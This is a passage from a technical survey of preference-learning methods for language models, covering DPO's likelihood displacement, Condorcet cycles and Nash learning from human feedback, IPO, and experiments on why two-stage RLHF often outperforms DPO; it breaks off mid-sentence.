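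*From r to Q* argues that some decline is expected. The implicit reward, averaged over answers from the reference model, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. Developers often produce the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its typical output and their average implicit reward must fall. In the paper's experiment without this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the probabilities of preferred answers also fall on test data.

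This account does not explain where the lost probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the decline "likelihood displacement" and reproduce it with one prompt and one-token answers. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. At the worst point in training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Similar declines occurred in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of reference model cannot be the whole cause.

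Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each token by a vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with another representing the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In a simplified case, the tokens lie on a line, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The direction is then 1 − 2 = −1, so a step changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by amounts proportional to 1, −1 and −2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

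For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score, which measures how similar two answers are in the network's internal representations. They trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell. Measures such as the number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the decline.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so much of the training made one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one. The researchers do not claim that this is typical. Because DPO often improves general instruction following, they infer that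 displacement is usually harmless there.

Adding a supervised term, −log π(y_w|x), to the loss directly rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answer likely. Methods such as CPO and RPO include a term of this kind, and it prevented the drop in the refusal experiment. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Training on human-labelled pairs of clearly different answers also avoided the problem.

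Another fix is to limit directly how far the probability of unjudged answers can rise. PPO deducts a KL penalty from the reward of every answer it samples, whereas DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi note, enforces the constraint only at its optimal solution and not during training. Their survey describes a hybrid, HyPO, that adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to DPO's loss. In the example where labellers compared only A and B, the policy that leaves C at 0.10 has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model, and the one that raises C to 0.80 has a divergence of 1.39. DPO's loss is the same for both policies, but HyPO's penalty is larger for the second. HyPO has to sample from the policy during training, but it needs no reward model.

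## Preferences that no single reward can represent

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it still assumes that people choose as if every answer had a score. A more radical objection is that a group's preferences may not fit any set of scores. If so, both DPO and the two-stage route fit the wrong kind of object, and training should use the comparisons in some other way.

### A cycle of three answers

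A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters, who might rank answers A, B and C like this:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no single reward function can match all three majority preferences. Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

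One can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these data. If the comparisons cover all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores, because each answer wins half of its comparisons. The exact solution is then the reference model, so training changes nothing.

If nobody compares C with A, the 2-to-1 odds in the other two pairs put A's reward log 2 above B's and B's log 2 above C's. The reward then predicts that raters prefer A to C 80% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time. Leaving out the A–B pair instead would rank B first, and leaving out B–C would rank C first. The ranking changes only because the same raters compared different pairs.

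Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that supplied the answers whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Their proof also implies that the reward ranks answers by their average win rate against that policy. If the answers come from the reference model of the earlier examples, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C ranks first because it beats the common answer A. If they come from a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, B ranks first because it beats C. Developers who retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons could therefore see its ranking change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

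Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't help when no single reward can represent the preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same optimal policy as the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it. This holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that some finite reward fits the data best.

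### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. With unlimited data, the estimate for a pair does not depend on how often the pair appeared in training.

A preference model gives no answer a score of its own, so training needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues define it through a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preference model judges their answers. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. The goal is

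π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

which is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent. Since both players have the same options, that result is exactly 1/2, so no policy beats π* more than half the time. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to C two times in three. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time is unbeatable, because A's win rate against it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, and so are B's and C's.

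Nash learning keeps the KL penalty and charges both players for moving away from the reference model:

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This version has exactly one equilibrium. For a fixed opponent, it is the ordinary KL-regularised objective with the win rate as the reward, so the equilibrium must satisfy

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

The formula for the exact solution still applies, but the reward in it now depends on the resulting policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. With reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.603, 0.174 and 0.223. C gains most because it beats A, the reference model's favourite, while B's probability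 falls because it loses to A. As β shrinks, the probabilities approach a third each, whereas a fixed reward with a single highest score would drive the policy to one answer.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent. Each round first builds an opponent m_t by mixing the current policy with the reference model, and then takes a step towards answers that beat it:

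m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

This is the mirror-descent step that keeps the new policy close to both the current policy and the reference model, with a win rate in place of a fixed reward. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π_T) after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The proof covers policies in which the probability of every answer can be adjusted separately. The version for language models is an approximation. The policy generates one answer, an approximate mixture generates another, and P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 replaces the advantage in a policy gradient with the usual KL penalty. A single number still weights each update, but it comes from one comparison between two answers.

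They tested this on the Reddit summaries, with PaLM 2, a large Google model, as the judge. Six versions of Nash-MD with different mixtures won between 28% and 60% of their comparisons with a policy trained by conventional RLHF. A version trained against the current policy alone won 49%. A policy trained only to beat the supervised model did so 94% of the time but won 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one method is superior, since the two approaches relied on different learned judges.

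### Judging a policy's answers against one another

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy trained against itself is enough to find the equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, two players who start with the same policy and follow the same update rule will always have the same policy, so one copy can stand in for both. This avoids training two competing policies, which would take more compute and make training unstable.

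Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several answers from the policy and has a judge compare each pair. An answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward. For a single prompt, the ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

In the cycle, if A is common, C has the highest win rate and gains probability. Once C is common, B gains, and then A again. The policy may keep circling, but the average of all the policies is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium without a KL penalty, provided that the learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Nash-MD's guarantee for the last policy is useful here because storing many copies of a language model to average them takes a lot of space.

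Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons. With cyclic preferences over three options, SPO almost exactly reached the equilibrium, while the reward model typically led the policy to a single option. When a hidden reward determined every comparison, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model. But when they flipped some labels at random, the reward model did noticeably better on some tasks. The researchers attribute this to averaging, because fitting one function to many noisy comparisons cancels some of the errors.

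The SPO paper also concedes that a reward model updated often enough resembles SPO. This fits the result about sampling, since a reward fitted to the current policy's answers ranks them by their win rate against that policy. The two approaches differ most when developers fit a reward once and then optimise against it for a long time.

Both methods keep a judge separate from the policy, which can be a person, a trained preference model or a prompted language model. Nash learning also keeps the regulariser. Neither method assumes that the judge's preferences come from a score, so an argument against scalar rewards does not count against using a judge.

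### Unanimous comparisons and IPO

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If every labeller prefers A to B, fitting the model requires an infinite gap between their rewards, because σ(z) only approaches 1 as z grows. The exact solution then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. This is common in small samples. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three labellers will all choose A in about half of cases.

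Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that training maximises. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of beating a sampled answer, minus the KL penalty. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability itself:

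E[P(y ≻ y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from μ, the fixed distribution that supplied the answers in the data. The reward for an answer is its win rate against μ, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose A and B are the only answers, μ and the reference model both give each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers A. A's win rate is then 3/4 and B's is 1/4, so IPO's optimal policy writes A with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy writes A every time for both values of β.

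IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, let

h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

For the best policy, h equals the difference between the two answers' win rates, divided by β. The win rates are unknown, but the recorded outcomes can replace them. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/β, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of h, so the two squared errors add up to

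(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + constant

and the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². DPO's loss on a single comparison keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's reaches its minimum at 1/(2β) and then rises. In a toy experiment with three answers, where A beat B and C and B beat C, DPO ended up always choosing A for every β tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was larger.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the reference model writes A twice as often as B and everyone prefers B, IPO with β = 1 has zero loss on that pair when B is still only 0.82 times as likely as A. A smaller β would correct this. Missing comparisons are harder to fix. If labellers compare only A and B, IPO's loss determines the ratio of their probabilities but, like DPO's, does not constrain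 the probability of C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the reference model can then grow without limit.

IPO also does not solve the problem of cycles, because it removes the Bradley–Terry formula but keeps a scalar reward. A win rate against a fixed distribution μ is still one number per answer, and when μ gives all three answers in the cycle the same probability, each has a win rate of 1/2. Munos and colleagues note that an online version, in which the opponent changes with the policy, approximates a Nash equilibrium.

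Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also identify an unexpected advantage of a separate reward model. In practice, developers regularise the model, so it never reaches the infinite reward gaps that fitting unanimous preference data exactly would require. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference model, a protection that DPO loses.

### Disagreement among raters

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also respects diverse preferences better than a reward does. In their example, one type of rater prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, a third prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, B has the highest reward, so a policy that only maximises reward always produces B. A slight increase in the first type's share would switch the choice to A. The equilibrium gives A and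 B probabilities of 0.338 each and C 0.323, and these would barely change with the same increase.

The contrast is sharp partly because it leaves out the KL penalty. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.02. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the exact solution makes B only 1.22 times as likely as A.

The equilibrium also does not protect minorities in general. If A and B are the only answers and 51% of people prefer A, the only equilibrium without a KL penalty is to write A every time. The answers vary in the original example because the preferences form a cycle, and disagreement alone would not be enough. Even with the cycle, someone who asks once receives one answer, and two raters in three would prefer a particular alternative to it.

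### Whether one score is good enough

A practical defence of the scalar reward is that it takes less computation and its errors may be small. A reward model can score 16 answers in 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least two samples to score an answer to a prompt. The scalar reward also lost little accuracy on the Reddit summaries, where Munos and colleagues' preference model predicted people's choices with about 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

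How much this limitation matters depends on how often people's preferences are cyclic, and the available figures are indirect. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations with different mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. The paper also proves that if each labeller's ranking is drawn independently from the Luce model, a standard statistical model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But under that model, the probability that a random labeller prefers one answer to another has the Bradley–Terry form, so the wider population has no cycles, and the ones in the proof come from which labellers happen to be on a finite panel.

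*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, counting a subject if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. This makes it plausible that raters who weigh accuracy and brevity differently could produce cycles too, but does not measure how often they do.

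Ordinary preference data can fail to show cycles in people's preferences. A cycle cannot appear when each prompt has only two answers, or when a single labeller ranks the answers, the format Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. Measuring how often cycles occur would require several people to judge the same three or more answers.

Language models, which often replace human judges, also make cyclic choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings. If that explanation also holds for groups of people, developers could keep scalar rewards and train one for each ordering, since a reward can represent the preferences of each of the three raters in the original example. Developers would still have to decide how to combine the rewards, and a majority vote among them would recreate the cycle.

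One could test directly whether a scalar reward is adequate by searching for a policy that beats the one trained on it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a suitable measure, which is 1/2 minus the policy's result against its strongest opponent, with the KL penalty applied to both players. Without the penalty, this measure is 1/6 for a policy that always writes A in the cycle and zero for the equilibrium policy. If it were also close to zero for a policy trained on a scalar reward, Nash learning would have little left to improve.

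## Do the two routes produce the same model?

Even when a single reward describes people's preferences, the two-stage route and DPO may produce different policies from the same comparisons. The theorems that establish their equivalence rely on conditions that real training does not fully meet, and the two-stage route has performed better in many experiments on language models. The possible causes researchers have studied are the limits of the networks, the number of comparisons, and the answers that the comparisons leave out.

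### What the networks can represent

Shi, Song and colleagues (*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, 2026) first assume that both routes have unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. They judge each final policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward. The outcome then depends on whether the reward model's network can represent the true reward and whether the policy's network can represent the exact solution to that objective.

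| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the exact solution** | Both routes reach it | DPO reaches it, the two-stage route may not |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage route finds the best policy available, DPO may not | Either route may do better |

A variant of the three-answer example shows how DPO can produce a worse policy than the two-stage route. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 0, −1 and 6, with β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the policy network cannot distinguish B from C, so training has to scale both probabilities by the same factor. C's reward is high enough that the best available policy raises the combined probability of B and C from 0.40 to 0.59. The two-stage route finds this policy if its reward model is accurate.

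DPO has to use that one shared factor to fit the comparison outcomes. If the compared answers come from the reference model, A is compared with B three times as often as with C, and A is preferred in 55% of these comparisons overall. DPO therefore lowers the combined probability of B and C to 0.35. The two-stage policy scores 0.37 on the KL-regularised objective. The DPO policy scores 0.26, which is worse than the untrained reference model's 0.30.

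If the reward model fails to distinguish B from C but the policy can tell them apart, the advantage shifts to DPO. The two-stage route then optimises a faulty score, while DPO can fit the comparisons exactly.

Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, in which people judge new pairs of answers during training. They prove that online DPO cannot always close the gap when only the policy network is too weak. When the policy and reward networks are too weak in the same way, the two-stage route and ordinary DPO produce equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both.

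The theory doesn't settle which case is typical. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size, because it has to represent how good every unfinished answer is likely to become, not only how good finished ones are. But developers often make the reward model smaller, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Their own experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and took the true reward from an existing model that scores harmlessness. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak or when both were. These results agree with the theory, but they do not show which network limits an ordinary pipeline, because the researchers weakened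 the networks on purpose.

### How many comparisons each route needs

The routes can differ when the number of comparisons is limited, even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token answers. The first token has d features, and the true reward depends on only k of them, plus one feature of the complete answer. A reward model therefore needs to find only k features of the first token.

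The policy's task is more complicated because it has to choose the first token before the second exists. Its score for the first token must include how well the answer is likely to continue, which depends on what the reference model would write next and can involve all d features. The reward is sparse, so most features have no effect on it, but DPO has to learn a function that is not sparse.

Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward differences predicted from n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while the error of a reward model restricted to k features is at most of order (k log d)/n. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.001 and 0.00007, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large. The example needs a million comparisons because the lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d².

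This advantage is harder to obtain in practice, because finding the best 10 features out of 1,000 may require searching about 10²³ combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, but they prove only that its error is at most of order √(k log d/n). In the example that is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The faster method may do better than this bound, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

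Real rewards may also be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a reward model worked well using 4.2% to 7.5% of its frozen features. With 1,000 features, the advantage would then fall from 14 times to between about 2 and 3.5 times. In their own test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

An earlier analysis found that the better route can change as the data grow. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are linear in d_R parameters and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P parameters, apart from the rescaling. Leaving out constants and a term that both routes share in similar form, the trained policy falls short of the best one by about

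√(d_R/n) for the two-stage route, and d_P/(βn) for DPO

If the reward and the policy each need 100 parameters and β = 0.1, the two routes have the same shortfall at 10,000 comparisons. At a million comparisons, the shortfall is 0.01 for the two-stage route and 0.001 for DPO. At 1,000 comparisons, it is 0.32 for the two-stage route and 1 for DPO. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a shortfall of 1 means DPO has no useful guarantee. If the policy needs 1,000 parameters and the reward still needs only 100, DPO doesn't match the two-stage route until there are a million comparisons.

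Nika and colleagues expect the two-stage route to do better for language models, which usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons. But their result for DPO requires a sufficiently large number of comparisons, so this is an extrapolation. They agree with Shi and colleagues about inadequate reward models. If no reward in the linear class matches the true one, the two-stage route keeps a constant error however much data it gets. DPO's error can shrink if developers lower β as the data grow.

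### Answers that the comparisons leave out

More comparisons help only if they include the relevant answers. *The Importance of Online Data* measures this by coverage, which limits the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), or how far a policy can raise an answer's probability above the reference model's. DPO's guarantee requires such a limit for every possible policy, while the two-stage route requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

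The proof uses three answers, A, B and C, and the reference model never produces C. Suppose the reference model produces A and B half the time each, β = 1, and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 lower than in the exact solution. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the policy predicts every recorded preference perfectly. But the probabilities of A and B are both exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times their correct values, so the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to C. The KL divergence is then infinite, because C has zero probability under the reference model.

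The two-stage route avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded. Its exact solution multiplies C's reference probability, which is zero, by a finite number, so C's probability stays at zero. More generally, if all scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β.

Real language models give every answer some probability, so DPO's divergence would be large instead of infinite. The limit for the two-stage route can also be very loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.05, it is 200, whereas two DPO policies trained on Reddit summaries had divergences of only 45 and 69 in the paper.

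If poor coverage is DPO's main problem, HyPO's KL penalty on fresh samples should help. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, and it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The HyPO paper acknowledges that PPO's published win rates on this task were still higher, so coverage probably explains only part of the gap.

### Comparisons on language models

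In 2024, groups led by Xu, Ivison, Tajwar and Tang compared the two routes experimentally. The table is based on the summaries in *The Importance of Online Data* and in Shi et al.

| Comparison (2024) | Result | Condition or proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PPO outperformed offline DPO | PPO rules out some bad policies that DPO's loss permits |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO could outperform DPO on Tülu 2 models | The reward model had to be good |
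| Tajwar and colleagues | Losses like DPO's worked best combined with fresh samples | Each brought a separate benefit |
| Tang and colleagues | Online methods repeatedly outperformed offline ones | Sampling from the current policy is indispensable |

PPO and offline DPO differ in their optimiser and training answers as well as their reward, so a win for PPO does not show how much the reward model contributed. PPO did no better than DPO in Malik and colleagues' runs, and it did worse in the original DPO experiments on film reviews, even with the true reward. That counts against Shi and colleagues' explanation that PPO lost on film reviews because its reward model was weak.

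Swamy and colleagues removed the difference in optimisers by using DPO for both routes. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they trained the policy directly on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model as the policy.

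The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries of each post became a new training pair, and DPO trained on these pairs with the same settings as before. The policy generated all its samples at the start, so "online" here means one round of new summaries, not continuous sampling. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated each training run three times.

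The online version clearly performed better, although all its labels came from a model trained on the offline data. Its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. A second pass of offline training did not remove the difference. One round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

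The researchers also checked whether the online version had only learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. They measured how well the policies fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The extra online round improved this measure too, so the gap is unlikely to be an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

### Six explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues examined six explanations. The simplest is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. Swamy and colleagues object that, by the data-processing inequality, the reward model's labels on those samples add no information about people's preferences. With enough computation, one could find the best policy for that reward model without sampling. But fresh samples might still help an optimiser with limited computation.

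The coverage explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the whole cause. They note that HyPO did not close the gap completely, that SimPO performs well without a reference model, and that their own online and offline versions used the same regulariser. The last point is weaker than it seems, because DPO's loss constrains the policy only on the answers in its training pairs, and those answers differed between the two versions.

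Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem, as Xu and colleagues suggested after comparing DPO with PPO, but here both versions used the same optimiser. Even with the same optimiser, redundant data might make a solution easier to find, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier when it already has only one solution. If so, more fresh samples should help further, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training data by adding prompts from the supervised stage, the win rate barely changed.

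Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, as the human comparisons came from many different policies. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved a policy that had finished offline DPO, which counts against the explanation.

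However, online training that started from the supervised model now only matched offline training. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model was merely relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. But online training's usual advantage also disappeared once the offline answers came from the model being trained, which supports the view that the source of the answers matters. GPT-4o both replaced the human labellers and served as the final judge, which weakens this evidence.

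The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a score made from the policy's log-probabilities alone. On held-out comparisons, the separate model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. The order was the same when they used the scores to choose the best of n summaries and increased n. But the difference also appears on answers like those in the training data, where poor generalisation to unfamiliar answers cannot explain it.

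### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, which relies on a generation–verification gap. For many problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. You can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but solving one takes more work. If the rule for judging summaries is similarly simple, a reward model may need fewer comparisons to learn it than a policy needs to learn to write good summaries.

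This seems to conflict with the exact correspondence between rewards and policies, but the conversion can be much harder in one direction. Take β = 1 and leave out the reference model. To obtain a reward from a policy, one adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. To obtain a policy from a reward, one has to know the value of each possible first token a, which is

Q(a) = log Σ_y exp(r(y))

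where the sum runs over every answer y that begins with a. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and summaries of 53 tokens, the maximum length in these experiments, there are about 10²⁴⁴ such answers. Reinforcement learning approximates the result of this calculation for a reward that is already known. DPO has to learn the result directly from comparisons.

The two networks are nearly identical, so they can represent equally many functions, and the reward model has no advantage by that measure. Swamy and colleagues also assume that training needs less data to find simple functions, even in a large network. Under this assumption, the reward model learns a simple rule, and the second stage has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies. They prove that, if the networks are adequate, restricting DPO to the same policies would make the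 two routes agree again, but they know no practical way to impose this restriction without first training a reward model.

Some evidence suggests that judging these summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

The explanation also predicts that the gap disappears when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this first with summaries of at most two words, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online training raised the win rate by at most about one point over offline DPO.

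Another test made the judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A reward model would in effect have to store the human summaries to compute this score, and a model that had stored them could write them out. Online training brought no improvement over offline DPO, while a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

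Both results fit the prediction, but other causes could have produced them. Twenty-five attempts at a two-word summary may contain few distinct answers, which would leave the reward model few options to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model received the post and the summary but not the human-written version that the summary was supposed to match. It may have learned to predict the score badly, and training on a bad reward would bring no gain under any of the six explanations.

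The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is also ambiguous. With unlimited comparisons, even DPO should learn to write well, so the gap should eventually close. It did not narrow as the data grew, and Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset was still far too small. That is possible, but if a small dataset can account for a steady gap, the experiment could not have counted against their explanation. They claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the other explanations.

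### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards often rank answers less accurately than separate reward models trained on the same data, but they propose a different cause. They reject the explanation that a policy ranks answers less accurately because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

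Their first argument is a proof that a policy can rank answers correctly and still rarely produce a correct one. An implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, not on how high that probability is. A policy can therefore score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 2, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may succeed only about seven times in a trillion and still rank every answer correctly.

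To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the model with the implicit reward could not generate any valid routes.

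The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must rank badly wherever writing is harder than judging. It only partly answers Swamy and colleagues, who want to explain why the final policies differ. A policy that can recognise valid routes but cannot produce them does not solve the user's problem. Razin and colleagues did not train a policy against the separate reward model, so their experiment does not show whether two-stage training would have produced a better policy.

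Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, a vector h. Suppose that training changes only the layer that produces the score. A small step on one comparison then changes the score of some other answer by

η g ⟨h_other, h_w − h_l⟩

where η is the step size, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. If a paraphrase of the preferred answer has a similar representation to the original, its score rises too, even if the two share no words.

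An implicit reward behaves differently because a language model has a separate output vector for each token. Suppose all answers are single tokens and the training data rank "Yes" above "No". If training updates only the output vectors, the vectors for all other tokens stay fixed. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" then shift by the same amount, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts.

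With longer answers, implicit rewards can be less accurate than guessing. The researchers trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement, this time updating the whole network. Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, separate reward models were still perfect, but implicit rewards scored agreement above disagreement only about 2% of the time.

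The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general conversations, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. Separate reward models were more accurate on these versions, and also on the original test answers. But on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. This pattern is consistent with implicit rewards having a specific weakness to changes in wording rather than a general weakness on unfamiliar material.

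This account can also explain part of Swamy and colleagues' evidence. ROUGE-L rewards particular words in a particular order, so a method that relies on wording should be at no disadvantage there. The account explains the two-word result less easily, because Razin and colleagues' proof applies even to answers of one token. Training policies by both routes on Hamiltonian cycles could help decide between the accounts, if the graphs were small enough for the starting model to find some valid cycles. Both groups tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models is uncertain.

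### Fresh labels for either route

Both routes have a common weakness, which may matter more than the differences between them. Inverse reinforcement learning corrects its reward on the learner's own behaviour, but training on comparisons does not. The formula for the exact solution shows why. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then changing the parameters of r changes the policy's log-probabilities according to

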